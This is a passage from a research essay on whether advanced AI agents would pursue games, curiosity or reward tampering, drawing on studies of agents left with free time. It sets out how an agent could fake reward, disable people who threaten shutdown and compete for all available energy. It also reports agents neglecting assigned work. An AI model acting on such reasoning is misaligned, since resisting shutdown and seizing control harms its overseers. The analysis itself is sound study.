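$$V_{\text{work}} = \frac{0.5}{1-0.99} = 50, \qquad V_{\text{fake}} = \frac{1-0.99^{50}}{1-0.99} \approx 39$$

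and the agent keeps working. The conclusion of the original argument fails here even though both premises are true. But if the agent could prevent the shutdown, faking would be worth 100. The threat that keeps it at work is also a reason to disable the people who make the threat.

Ring and Orseau reached a similar conclusion in 2011. They argue that when the world can alter an agent's code, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can have the same best strategy as an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. It fakes its reward but still receives information about the outside world, which it uses to stay safe. Staying safe is harder for the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, because they must replace their observations with false ones and so can't see danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first find somewhere safe, by hiding, negotiating or eliminating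 threats.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI in control of its own reward could still have reason to acquire unlimited resources. If the reward has no upper limit, for example, the AI might want ever more memory to store a larger number, as Yampolskiy notes. A maximum reward removes that motive, but the AI would still want to protect its supply of reward.

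Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne developed the argument in 2022. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article by Cohen and Hutter in The Conversation, explains it with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. An agent sees the number through a camera and receives it as reward. Its experience so far fits equally well with the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that it equals the number the camera records. To find out which is right, the agent can put paper with a different number in front of the camera. It will then learn that reward depends on what the camera records, and will try to make sure that the camera records a 1 for ever. The agent can always use more energy to reduce the risk that an asteroid or a person will damage the camera, so it ends up competing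 with people for all available energy.

The argument assumes that the agent plans to maximise long-term reward, which Turner disputes. It also assumes that the agent thinks of the camera hypothesis, does not start out strongly convinced that the box is what matters, and can test the difference with little effort. Finally, it assumes that an agent could gain that much power and that a sufficiently advanced agent could defeat people who resist. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* adds that, unlike a heroin addict, the agent would not lose mental ability through its habit.

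How much the agent gains by protecting itself depends on how far ahead it looks. If it already receives the maximum reward of 1 per step and there is a chance $q$ at each step of losing the supply for good, its prospects are worth

$$V = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-q)}$$

Suppose the risk $q$ is one in a thousand. With a discount factor of 0.999, removing the risk raises the value from 500 to 1,000. With a factor of 0.9, it raises the value only from 9.9 to 10, so even a modest effort to remove it would not be worthwhile. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* lists short-sighted agents as a possible solution, along with agents that avoid risk or imitate people.

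Reward-seeking models differ from one another in a similar way. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that a model that cares only about the return on a single action may be less likely to seize power than one that cares about a whole episode, though the two would usually behave alike. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also from Redwood Research, considers reward-seeking models safer in many ways than models that scheme against people from the start, but describes how reward-seeking models could still take control from people.

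Some of these wants may be easy to meet. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers give a model the high scores it wants, as long as it has not behaved dangerously and doing so does not make it less useful. That might satisfy a model that wants a good grade for its latest answer, but not Cohen's agent, which wants to be certain of its reward forever, because no developer can guarantee that.

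## Arguments over whether a general AI would want games or get bored

A curiosity bonus or a badly chosen score can distract even a simple agent. It is a separate question whether intelligence alone would make a general AI want games or tire of its work. Some people expect it would, because they think a general intelligence has to be curious or would be bored by dull work. Others expect training to leave the AI with tastes that a game could exploit.

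### Curiosity and the theory of fun

An agent in an unfamiliar world cannot know in advance which facts will matter, so it has to investigate some things with no obvious use. General intelligence may therefore need curiosity. If it does, and if games offer a steady supply of things to learn, a general AI would want to play them.

Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, gives an exact version of the link between curiosity and fun. He equates fun with learning progress and measures it by compression, meaning the number of bits an agent saves in storing its experience when it finds a pattern. Suppose an agent has watched 1,000 moves in a game that allows eight different moves. A plain list takes 3 bits per move, or 3,000 bits. The agent then finds a rule that takes 200 bits to write down and predicts all but 50 of the moves. For each exception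 it has to store the move itself, at 3 bits, and its place in the list, at about 10 bits. The total is now

$$200 + 50 \times (3 + 10) = 850 \text{ bits}$$

so the discovery was worth 2,150 bits of fun. Finding the same rule again is worth nothing.

In *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide* (2016), Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues suggest that games are a good source of new patterns to learn. They cite game designer Raph Koster's view that a game is fun only as long as the player is learning from it, and conclude that an AI trying to improve itself could have a reason to play.

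This argument depends most on the premise that a general AI would value learning for its own sake. Schmidhuber's theory describes what an agent built to his design would enjoy, but doesn't show that every general AI would work that way. Even if one did, it would pursue whatever it learned from fastest, which might be its assigned work. It might also find enough to learn without games or anything else outside itself. Schmidhuber points out that an agent rewarded for finding patterns in its own computations would look for new mathematical laws, so it might neglect its tasks to do mathematics instead.

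In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) define fun as depending on both the mind and the activity. By their definition, a mind has fun with a piece of information if it can turn the information into knowledge and either finds that knowledge new or enjoys working it out. They give washing dishes as an example of an activity people don't find fun, but allow that another mind might enjoy what people find tedious, or might not seek fun at all. A general AI that learned unfamiliar subjects well but lost interest in anything irrelevant to its task would be evidence against the argument from curiosity.

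### Boredom with dull work

In *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?* (Scientific American, 2021), the philosopher Andreas Elpidorou suggests that a superintelligence in confinement would need something to engage it. Elpidorou does not claim that machine boredom is certain, but argues that smarter and more autonomous machines are likely to have something like it. He thinks we should worry about what such machines would do, because bored people have set forests on fire and stolen a tank.

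He supports the first premise by defining boredom in terms of its function. Boredom signals to an agent that its situation does not meet its expectations for engagement, and pushes it to do something else. Without boredom, an agent might learn the same fact over and over, or find one stimulus endlessly amusing.

Engineers have built functions like this. In *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (2018), agents with a form of boredom consistently learned better models of their world than other curious agents. *Skill Learning by Autonomous Robotic Playing using Active Learning and Creativity* (2017) describes a robot that can refuse a task out of boredom. Its probability of being bored is

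$$P(\text{bored}) = 1 - \beta \hat H$$

where $\hat H$ is its uncertainty about how to prepare for the task, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is its immunity to boredom, also between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot has four ways to prepare and $\beta = 1$. If it considers all four equally good, $\hat H$ is 1 and it is never bored. If it gives 97% of the probability to one and 1% to each of the others, $\hat H$ is about 0.12, and it is bored 88% of the time. This makes sense for a robot that is practising, because it moves on to things it has not mastered. In a factory, the same rule would make it most likely to refuse the jobs it knew best.

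Elpidorou's two premises seem to rely on different kinds of boredom. If boredom is only a mechanism that moves an agent out of unproductive situations, a learning agent may well need it, but arson by bored people is weak evidence of how that agent would behave. If boredom means the full human state, including its unpleasantness, the evidence about people is more relevant, but a learning agent's need to change activities does not show that it would have this state. The functional definition also doesn't specify what would bore the agent. An agent that expected progress on its task might find a game unsatisfactory and go back to work.

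Language models provide some evidence for the first premise. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports an experiment in which models chose between a longer and a shorter version of the same task. They usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and across 20 models, this gap tended to be larger in those with greater general capability. The correlation was weakest when the researchers left out Google's Gemini models, at 0.49, which was on the edge of statistical significance. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), a model asked to count from 1 to 1 billion reported that it was "not motivated due to the repetitive and time-intensive nature" of the task.

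These models learned from human writing, in which people often complain about tedious work, so they may have copied the aversion rather than developed it as a result of being intelligent. Choosing a shorter task when offered one also differs from abandoning a task. The boredom argument would look much weaker if highly capable agents did dull work for long periods, with a game freely available, without leaving the work or becoming careless.

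### Superstimuli

An agent could have a weakness for games without being curious or bored. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described how this happens to people in his 2007 essay *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*. A candy bar contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything people ate while human taste was evolving. Tastiness used to be a fairly reliable sign of healthy food, but a candy bar is tasty without being healthy. Yudkowsky calls this a superstimulus, an artificial input that triggers an attraction more strongly than the things that shaped that attraction.

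He regards video games as another superstimulus. A game can set challenges that are neither too easy nor impossible, reward the player at irregular intervals and display a score that keeps rising. By 2007, at least three people had died after playing online games for days without rest.

Yudkowsky was writing about people and markets, so his argument has to be extended to cover AI. Suppose a coding agent saw a green message in training whenever its program passed a test, and came to like green messages. If an hour of work produced five of them and an hour of a puzzle game produced a hundred, the agent might find the game far more attractive.

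The CoinRun and maze agents show that training can leave an agent pursuing a stand-in for what its designers rewarded. It is less clear that a stronger version of the stand-in would attract an agent more. The coding agent has never seen a hundred green messages in an hour, and its training does not determine whether it would find them irresistible or ignore them.

Existing games are also superstimuli for people because companies compete to make them more addictive. Yudkowsky guesses that making a game 5% more addictive might win half of a competitor's customers. Nobody has tuned World of Warcraft to appeal to an AI, and something that appealed to an AI might not look like entertainment to us. But a language model may have picked up some human tastes from its training text, and a website that earned money from AI agents' visits would have reason to learn what held their attention.

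Yudkowsky notes that people can use abstract thought to recognise when a tempting act would be harmful, though resisting it takes effort. An AI might likewise foresee that a game would interfere with its task and avoid playing. But it would do so only if it cared more about the task than the game, since foresight would otherwise make it better at finding time to play.

Researchers could test the argument by training an agent to like some feature and then offering it exaggerated versions. If its preference levelled off or fell once the feature became stronger than anything in training, the argument would be much weaker.

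### Intelligence without a taste for games

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. An agent can use these skills to count grains of sand or to cure a disease, and getting better at them does not make it want anything else. Bostrom concludes that we cannot assume a superintelligence would share the things intelligent people value, such as scientific curiosity, refined culture or simple pleasures.

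He makes exceptions for very simple systems, which might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and for minds that urgently want to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. He also says the thesis concerns which combinations are possible, not how easy they would be to build.

The thesis therefore counts against the claim that a general AI must want games, but it doesn't show that one wouldn't want them. A superintelligence that wanted only to play solitaire would also be consistent with the thesis. Bostrom suggests predicting what a particular AI will want from what its designers intended, if they are competent enough to achieve it, and from any human brain they copied to make it. A copied brain might keep its owner's love of chess. One can also predict some of what an AI will want by asking what would be useful for almost any final goal.

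The thesis assumes that skill at planning is separable from what one plans for. Because it is a claim about possibility, a few playful AIs would not refute it. It would be more troubling if systems with unrelated designs and training data all came to like games as they became more capable, since this would suggest that in practice a liking for games develops with intelligence. The growing aversion to tedious tasks is a similar trend, but the models in that study presumably learned from much of the same text.

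### Curiosity as a means to an end

Even if intelligence does not fix an agent's final goals, curiosity might be so useful that nearly every intelligent agent would acquire it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dispute this argument in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say it offers a false choice between delighting in discovery and having no interest in learning, because an agent can also investigate things when it expects the information to be useful.

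An agent could investigate things with no obvious use even if it had no curiosity. A curious person might dig up an odd patch of ground and find treasure. The agent could notice that such checks sometimes find something valuable and make it a policy to investigate odd patches when doing so takes little effort.

The value of information is the difference between how well an agent expects to do if it learns something before deciding and how well it expects to do if it decides now:

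$$\mathrm{VOI} = E_x\Bigl[\max_a E[U \mid a, x]\Bigr] - \max_a E[U \mid a]$$

Here $a$ is the agent's action, $U$ is how well things turn out by its own standards, and $x$ is what it might learn.

Suppose an agent has to load 1,000 vans as quickly as possible and comes across a puzzle game about packing blocks. The first level demonstrates a packing method that is equally likely to be 2 seconds faster or 2 seconds slower per van than the agent's own. If the agent switched without playing, it would gain nothing on average. If it plays the level, it finds out which method is faster and switches only if the new one is, so the level is worth

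$$0.5 \times 2 \times 1000 = 1000 \text{ seconds}$$

Playing a level takes 100 seconds, so the agent plays. Suppose each later level offers a refinement that matters half as much as the one before.

| Level | Expected saving (seconds) | Cost of playing (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 500 | 100 |
| 3 | 250 | 100 |
| 4 | 125 | 100 |
| 5 | 62.5 | 100 |

The agent stops after the fourth level, with an expected net saving of 1,475 seconds. It stops because the fifth level would take more time than it saved, though someone watching might think it had lost interest in the game. If it had found the game with fewer than 100 vans left, it would not have played even the first level.

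An agent rewarded for learning progress might keep playing as long as it was getting better at the game. The van-loading agent stops when playing no longer helps it load vans, even if it could still learn much from the later levels. It would never start a card game unrelated to packing. As Bostrom notes, information is worth nothing in this kind of calculation if the agent knows it will never affect its decisions.

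Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely explore only when doing so served its goals, not out of a love of discovery, partly because it would then not get distracted by "useless puzzle games". They compare adding a love of discovery to such an agent to taking a pill that makes you love opening car doors. You already open car doors when you need to drive somewhere, and the pill might leave you opening and closing the door instead of going to the shops.

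### Whether an agent needs boredom to move on

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same case about boredom. An agent has to decide when to stop looking for better options and settle on the best one it has found, but it can do this without disliking repetition. They imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat as much tasty cheesecake as possible. It might use up a galaxy trying recipes until further improvements became negligible, then eat the best kind over and over until the end of time. *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, another part of the supplement, adds that if an AI did experience boredom, it would be bored by different things than people are.

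But an agent without boredom might also play games for longer. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *In Praise of Boredom* describes hypothetical aliens who all play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever discovered, again and again. Boredom is one reason people stop playing a game. An AI that valued the excitement of play and never got bored might have no reason to stop. So whether an AI wants to play matters more than whether it can get bored.

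Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore depends on an AI being interested in new things only as a means to something else. They concede that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* suggests that seeking information is so important for learning and long-term reward that living things may have come to value it for its own sake, through evolution or development, and to find activities that provide no information unpleasant.

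Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI that started out with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. But in another of their examples, an AI that wants only to make titanium cubes would refuse to start pursuing happiness instead. An AI that valued play for its own sake would likewise refuse to remove its desire to play. They allow for this by making an exception for AIs that prefer to seek information in an emotional way.

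The exact calculation is also usually too difficult to carry out. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, propose that human boredom is a signal of the value of exploring, which people must weigh against the reward they would give up. This puts them between the two sides, since boredom would then do the work of the calculation. They describe a common rule of thumb that adds a bonus to the estimated value $Q_i$ of each option:

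$$\text{score}_i = Q_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_i}}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of choices the agent has made, and $n_i$ is the number of times it has chosen option $i$. The agent picks the option with the highest score.

Suppose work is worth 1 per turn and a game is worth 0, and the agent has tried the game ten times. While the agent works, the game's bonus slowly rises and the bonus for work falls. After about 670 choices in total, the game has the higher score and the agent tries it an eleventh time, though it has never gained anything from it. These visits become rarer but never stop. The agent goes back because the rule counts how often it has tried each option and doesn't account for whether the game could ever be useful, not because it is curious about the game or enjoys it.

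If agents kept investigating things they knew to be irrelevant, that would be evidence against the prediction that an AI would be curious only as a means to an end. The language model that sometimes picked up a useless key may be a small example, although habit would also explain it.

### What developers would train away

Developers have a commercial reason to get rid of any habit of playing games. Customers pay for finished work, and if an agent spent a tenth of its time on games, each task would take about 11% more computing time. A developer who noticed this would treat it as a fault and train the agent to stop.

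This argument assumes that developers would notice a wish to play and that training would remove it, not just stop the AI from showing it in tests, but neither is certain. The CoinRun agent's behaviour gave no sign that it had learned the wrong goal until someone moved the coin. A liking for games could likewise go unnoticed if no games were available in training. The Google agents that took up old bug reports without being asked were already doing real work for developers, so some tendency to stray from assigned tasks had survived training.

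Some designers might want an agent that is easier to interrupt. *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (2017) recommends building in "goal fatigue" to keep an agent from pursuing any one goal obsessively. The fatigue would gradually make the agent less able to suppress its other goals and more responsive to its surroundings. Switching between assigned tasks would not count as distraction, but the same fatigue could make the agent more likely to respond to a game.

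If detours remained common in commercial agents after developers had measured them and tried for years to reduce them, that would count against the claim that market pressure will solve the problem.

### How a superintelligence might play with people

Isaksen and colleagues think there is a significant probability that superintelligences would play games. Their designers might give them a wish to play, or develop them from game-playing systems that already had one. A superintelligence that began as a copy of a human brain might keep the human play instinct. Others might play for practice, as young animals do when they fight without hurting each other. They might also play with people to study us, since we would be the most advanced general intelligences on the planet besides them, and hard to predict in detail.

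Isaksen and colleagues imagine these games by looking at how adults play with children, experts with novices and people with animals, then putting humans in the weaker role. The table gives some of their examples.

| Kind of game | How people play it | How a superintelligence might play it with people |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Hide and seek with a child, golf with a handicap | Worldwide treasure hunts, car chases in which nobody can get hurt |
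| Learning | Coaching a novice, teaching a dog tricks | Games that teach quantum mechanics, contests over whose human has learned the most |
| Observational | Birdwatching, watching children at a playground | Studying people from a distance, building historical settings for people to explore |
| Domination | Bullfighting, killing beginners' characters in online games | Forcing people to play, gambling on human contests, breeding people for competitions |

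These examples show what could happen if a superintelligence wanted to play. They are weak evidence that it would want to, because adults, experts and pet owners are people and already have a human liking for games. If a highly capable AI could play at any time but did so only when a game taught it something useful, that would be evidence that it had not inherited a wish to play.

This would not count against playing games as practice. Isaksen and colleagues write that a risk-free environment with tasks difficult enough to teach a lot "can simply be called a game". By this definition a flight simulator is a game, and an AI might use many such games to prepare for its work. Like the agent loading vans, it would have a reason to stop when further practice was no longer worthwhile.

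Game playing might be most dangerous when it is an AI's assigned task rather than a distraction from it. Isaksen and colleagues imagine an AI whose designers programmed it to win as many games as possible. Once it became superintelligent, it might force everyone alive to play against it constantly, because that could be the best way to keep winning.

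## What language-model agents do when given no task

If a liking for games comes with intelligence, capable agents should show it when they are free to do whatever they like. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT put coding agents on a virtual island with no goal, and news reports said that the agents had started to play. Other experiments have given agents weeks of free time on the internet, or hours with nothing but a countdown. These agents had no task to neglect, but their choices may hint at what would distract an agent that had one.

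### Thirty hours on an island

The main experiment used 13 agents running on the model Claude Opus 4.7, each alone on its own copy of the island for 30 hours. The island has raised platforms, the tallest of which is the Spire, and twelve cubes, a rock and a ring that an agent can carry, stack and throw. The agent reads a list of objects and their positions instead of seeing pictures, and acts through six text commands, including jump, place and throw. The one rule the designers left for the agents to discover is that throwing the rock hard enough produces new cubes.

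Every hour, a program put the objects back and restarted the agent with an empty working text. The model's parameters never changed, so the agent kept only what it had written in its files, which included a diary and a file of facts and techniques.

Eight agents reached the top of the Spire and four built a tower at least ten cubes high. One agent laid the ring flat on a ledge as a basketball hoop and threw cubes at it from below, then set up ten cubes as bowling pins and rolled the rock at them. After it lost the ring in the sea, it built a heart out of cubes as a memorial. Another agent spent 25 consecutive hours drawing figures on the ground, including a butterfly and a sailboat.

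The agents also tested the island's physics. Six found that a cube thrown during a jump goes much higher, because it picks up some of the body's speed. One of them reasoned that a throw while falling should go lower than one from the ground, tried it, and was right. The researchers hadn't known that their simulator allowed this. At other times the agents rested. One wrote that it was resting on the edge of a galaxy it had built, then answered each prompt to continue with a single full stop.

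### Whether this was play

Cloos and colleagues looked for four signs of play, which they took from the historian Johan Huizinga, the sociologist Roger Caillois, the philosopher Bernard Suits and the biologist Gordon Burghardt.

One island agent placed eight cubes around a monument and tried to circle it by hopping from cube to cube without touching the ground. Such self-imposed rules are central to Suits's account of games, in which playing means voluntarily accepting unnecessary obstacles. Huizinga says that players treat the rules as binding once they adopt them.

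One of Burghardt's five criteria for recognising play in animals is that the animal repeats a behaviour, but not in a rigid form. On the island, one agent's game of throw-and-catch developed over many hours into juggling several objects.

Caillois called make-believe "mimicry", in which a player accepts an imaginary world while knowing it is pretend. One agent arranged twelve cubes as a clock face and, at 16:00, went to stand at four o'clock as the hour hand.

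Burghardt, Huizinga and the psychologist Jean Piaget all describe play as something done for its own sake. The best example of this from the island is an agent that believed it had juggled two cubes for 50 cycles. It then noticed that all 50 had taken 2.4 seconds, less time than a single throw takes to come down, so it had been grabbing the cubes just after letting go of them. It cancelled the record and kept trying until it managed ten real cycles, though nobody had asked it to juggle.

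A language model searched the records for episodes showing at least one of these signs. It found 495 in the 13 Claude runs (about 38 per run), 75 in five GPT-5.5 runs (15 per run) and 112 in five Kimi K2.6 runs (about 22 per run). These counts depend on a generous definition. An episode counted if the agent set itself a new goal, and an agent without a task has no other kind of goal. The first episode in the catalogue, an attempt to climb the Spire, could be called either play or work. An episode also counted if the agent abandoned its own goal, which was taken as evidence that it held its goals lightly. In an agent with an assigned task, the same behaviour could be a symptom of distraction.

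The researchers also compared three Claude models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7, over ten hours on the island. Opus, the most capable, scored about five times as high as Haiku on every sign. This is weak evidence that playfulness grows with ability. Each score is the sum of the ratings for all an agent's episodes, so an agent that does more will score higher. Opus 4.7 is also newer than the other two, and its training may have differed in ways unrelated to ability.

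Comparing GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.7 is a better test of whether ability explains the difference, because the two were about equally good at the command-line tasks that Mavali and colleagues used to measure distraction. GPT-5.5 did far less on the island than Opus 4.7. Only one of its five agents recorded building a tower, and its agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files. However, GPT-5.5 ran in a different coding assistant, which may have contributed to the difference.

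### How much the set-up encouraged play

Each agent's instructions included a file called SOUL.md, which read, "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily," and described the agent as loving to explore. An agent that explores after reading this may only be following instructions.

To check, the researchers ran five more Claude agents without the file and with a much shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 had the file and still did less than Claude, so the file does not seem to be the main cause. The check was limited because the researchers compared only the activities that agents recorded in their memory files, and the catalogue of play episodes does not cover these five runs. The five agents also still had the template for their file of facts, which included instructions to note hypotheses and what would confirm or refute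 them. Those instructions may have encouraged the physics experiments.

The automatic prompt to continue is a more serious problem for interpreting the runs. The model frequently said it was finished and ended its turn, as it would after an ordinary job. Each time, the program replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." An agent could still rest by sending full stops, but it could not end the session. So the runs show what Claude does when it is repeatedly prompted to continue, and they may be weak evidence of what it would start unprompted.

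The hourly restarts also mattered, because the researchers found that without them an agent became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops. The 30 hours of varied activity were 30 separate one-hour runs, and an agent had an obvious reason to build something new when it could read in its diary what it had already built.

The scoring also has a weakness, because Claude Opus 5 judged the comparison of Claude models. The researchers removed the models' names and told the judge to count only actions with visible results on the island, so an agent could not raise its score just by saying it was having fun. But the judge also read what the agents wrote, and Opus 4.7 describes its exploits very enthusiastically, which could affect how playful an ambiguous action looks.

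### The same agents with a goal

After the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave each agent an hour to pursue an assigned goal in a fresh copy of the island. They compared these agents with 13 otherwise identical ones with blank memory files.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 62% built more than two, at most 16 | 15% built more than two, at most 6 |
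| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | About the same, but two agents managed only 4 cubes | About the same |

Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-cube towers, so an agent could build more only if it knew that the rock makes cubes. When the researchers erased every mention of this from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other goals stayed the same. When they erased another agent's notes on throwing during a jump, the time it needed to get a cube onto the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes.

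Some notes did harm. One agent had written that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them and it should throw them instead. Its towers grew significantly taller once the researchers erased this note. The agent that drew butterflies had recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never got onto a platform, in its free time or when it had a goal.

These results support the view that play can be practice, even for a model whose parameters are fixed, as long as it keeps notes. They don't show that play is better practice than work, because the comparison agents had spent no time on the island. Thirty hours of assigned exercises might have taught an agent more.

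For agents that had a goal, the paper reports only what they had achieved by the end of the hour and does not measure how much they played. An agent could score badly because it played, believed something false or was clumsy. An agent could also score well and still play, for example by building six towers in forty minutes and juggling for the other twenty.

In one published transcript, an inexperienced agent had to build as many five-cube towers as possible. It built two, concluded that its twelve cubes weren't enough for a third, and tried "interesting things" such as jumping and throwing. It then set itself the "fun challenge" of climbing a plateau to fetch a rock. When it brought the rock down, a new cube appeared. The agent worked out that throwing the rock produced more cubes, and went back to building until it had five towers.

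The agent believed it had finished, so it was not clearly neglecting its task. The detour also helped with the task, since the agent would probably have stopped at two towers without it. But the agent could not have known this when it set out, and it was presumably still receiving the automatic message that it could do whatever it wanted. In the transcript, though, the agent stopped exploring once it saw a way to make progress on its goal.

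The researchers could find out how typical this is by labelling the activities in the goal-directed runs as they did for the free ones. With 26 agents and four goals, that would cover 104 hours. Their current method ignores anything shorter than five minutes, so they would need to label shorter activities to catch brief detours.

### Free weeks on the internet

The AI Village, run by the research initiative AI Digest, is more like an ordinary workplace. According to the AI Village blog, each agent has its own computer, full internet access and a group chat with the others. The organisers usually assign a goal but sometimes let the agents choose.

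AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* describes a week in August 2025 when AI agents had no assigned task. Two of them played games, with Claude Opus 4 playing the number puzzle 2048 and Claude Opus 4.1 working through Sudoku. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an eight-article newsletter, several agents compiled reports on software bugs that were probably their own mistakes, and OpenAI's o3 spent days looking for a spreadsheet that had never existed.

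The games look less like a spontaneous choice given that the agents' assigned goal the week before, according to AI Digest, was to complete as many games as possible. Opus 4.1 was already playing 2048 and other puzzles that week, and o3 was already looking for its spreadsheet when it should have been playing games. Both the games and the office work were at least partly carried over from that week.

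Later free weeks produced few games, though the organisers steered the agents in other ways. In October 2025, they asked agents to avoid documents, spreadsheets and bug reports. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) lists generative art, a news digest and a program to fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day among the results. In December, agents built dashboards, cleared their inboxes and exchanged philosophical letters with people, according to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025). Two Gemini agents compiled an "Atlas of Friction" about faults in their computers, until an organiser told them that most were their own errors.

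In February 2026, the Village's organisers urged the agents to keep working and not to sleep or wait. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 52 essays on the problems of groups of AI agents, while other agents expanded a log of the Village's history from 276 events to 487. A second AI Digest account of the same week describes about nine agents starting the same small web design task at once, so their choices were hardly independent.

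Some agents still played games. During a holiday in July 2025, o3 ran a role-playing game about a cyberpunk heist. AI Digest reports that in one week in mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.7 got perfect scores in four Infocom text adventures and wrote 1,000 essays. AI Digest's *Build your own interactive world!* (2026) records that in one earlier period, the goal of Claude's group of agents was to choose their own goals.

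Most of these accounts were written by language models and contain mistakes. In the August 2025 account, Opus 4 makes its first 512 tile days before its first 128 tile, which is impossible because a 512 tile is made by merging 128 tiles. The broad pattern is still informative. The agents had the whole internet available, including more games than anyone could play, and they mostly made documents, software and records of their own activities.

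### Ten hours and a countdown

In *Does AI Get Bored?*, the software engineer Tim Kellogg told models that they had "10 hours" to use however they wanted. The time remaining depended on how much text a model had written. With a budget of 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), a model that had written 30,000 had seven hours left. The only reply it ever received was the time remaining.

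Most of the 14 models in Kellogg's comparison ended up sending nearly the same message again and again, which he calls collapse. Many kept asking what the user needed or offering to set a timer. Kimi K2 drew clock faces, and DeepSeek R1 wrote pages of methods for converting the remaining time into minutes. GPT-5 was the exception. In one run it planned and carried out a series of activities, inventing a programming language, writing a five-part story and practising memory exercises.

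Some models also had tools for drawing, searching the web or jumping through simulated time. They mostly ignored the drawing tool, and their web searches were usually to find something for the user.

Kellogg likens collapse to boredom, but boredom would lead an agent to look for something else to do. A collapsed model keeps doing the same thing and can't start a game, so games would be unlikely to distract it.

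Collapse also depends on the set-up. Kellogg's AI agent wrote up further tests in *What Happens When You Leave an AI Alone?* (Strix, 2025). GPT-4o-mini, told to follow its curiosity for 30 rounds, collapsed in 47% of its output, and in 34% when given a persona. Two other personas, one of them 651 lines long, did not reduce collapse. A Qwen model with 80 billion parameters stayed varied in these tests, though what appears to be the same model always collapsed in Kellogg's tests. The measure compares only the words in successive messages, so a model could repeat one idea in different words and still score as varied.

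In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six models a memory store and a way to message an operator, and told them they could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. GPT-5 and o3 took up projects in every run, and one o3 agent designed a new algorithm inspired by ants. Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised about its own nature in all its runs. The other three models varied between runs, and some of their agents experimented on themselves. One Gemini agent, for example, predicted what it would do first in the next cycle and got it wrong.

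The agents' surroundings seem to explain much of the difference between these studies. Agents with cubes and a ring built towers and played basketball. Agents with office software wrote reports, agents with only a memory store examined themselves, and models that received only a countdown wrote about time. An agent that plays on an island may do so because there is little else to do there, rather than from any particular taste for play.

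### From free time to work

An agent gives up nothing by playing when it has nothing else to do. Suppose one agent values an hour of idling at 0, an hour of stacking cubes at 1 and an hour of its assigned work at 10. A second agent has the same values except that it puts work at 0.5. Left on the island with no task, both would stack cubes all day, and an observer could not tell them apart. If they were given a job, the first would do it and the second would keep stacking cubes. Distraction depends on how an agent ranks play against its task, and none of these studies gave agents a choice between the two.

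The little evidence available suggests that a playful model is not always easily distracted. Claude Opus 4.7 had over twice as many play episodes per run as GPT-5.5 on the island, but it was far better at resisting irrelevant instructions in Mavali and colleagues' tests. These are only two models, and obeying a stray instruction is different from giving in to a game.

An agent's behaviour in its free time may be a better guide to what it does when a task constrains it less. Szeider suggests that an agent's habits without a task could reappear when its instructions are ambiguous or when it is recovering from an error. The agent that went exploring after its second tower fits this, since it thought it had finished. If such habits do carry over, current models are more likely to be distracted by documents, side projects and imaginary bugs than by games. The Village's organisers complain that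 even when GPT-5 and o3 have assigned goals, they neglect them in favour of spreadsheets.

Cloos and colleagues would like to strengthen agents' tendency to play, as a kind of childhood before work, but they acknowledge that this could conflict with following instructions. They write that a robot in a factory should not improvise. The island would be a good place to test for that conflict. An experimenter could give agents a long, dull job there, such as carrying cubes one at a time to a distant platform, leave the ring and the rock within reach, and replace the invitation to do whatever they want with a neutral prompt. Comparing the results with runs without the ring and rock would show how much the toys reduced the agents' work.

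## Whether language models prefer some stimuli to their work

Unlike the agents on the island, language models in preference studies have to choose between two things, and sometimes have to give something up to get their choice. The results show which subjects and images some models favour and how much they will give up for them, though researchers did not design these experiments to study distraction.

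### How to measure a preference

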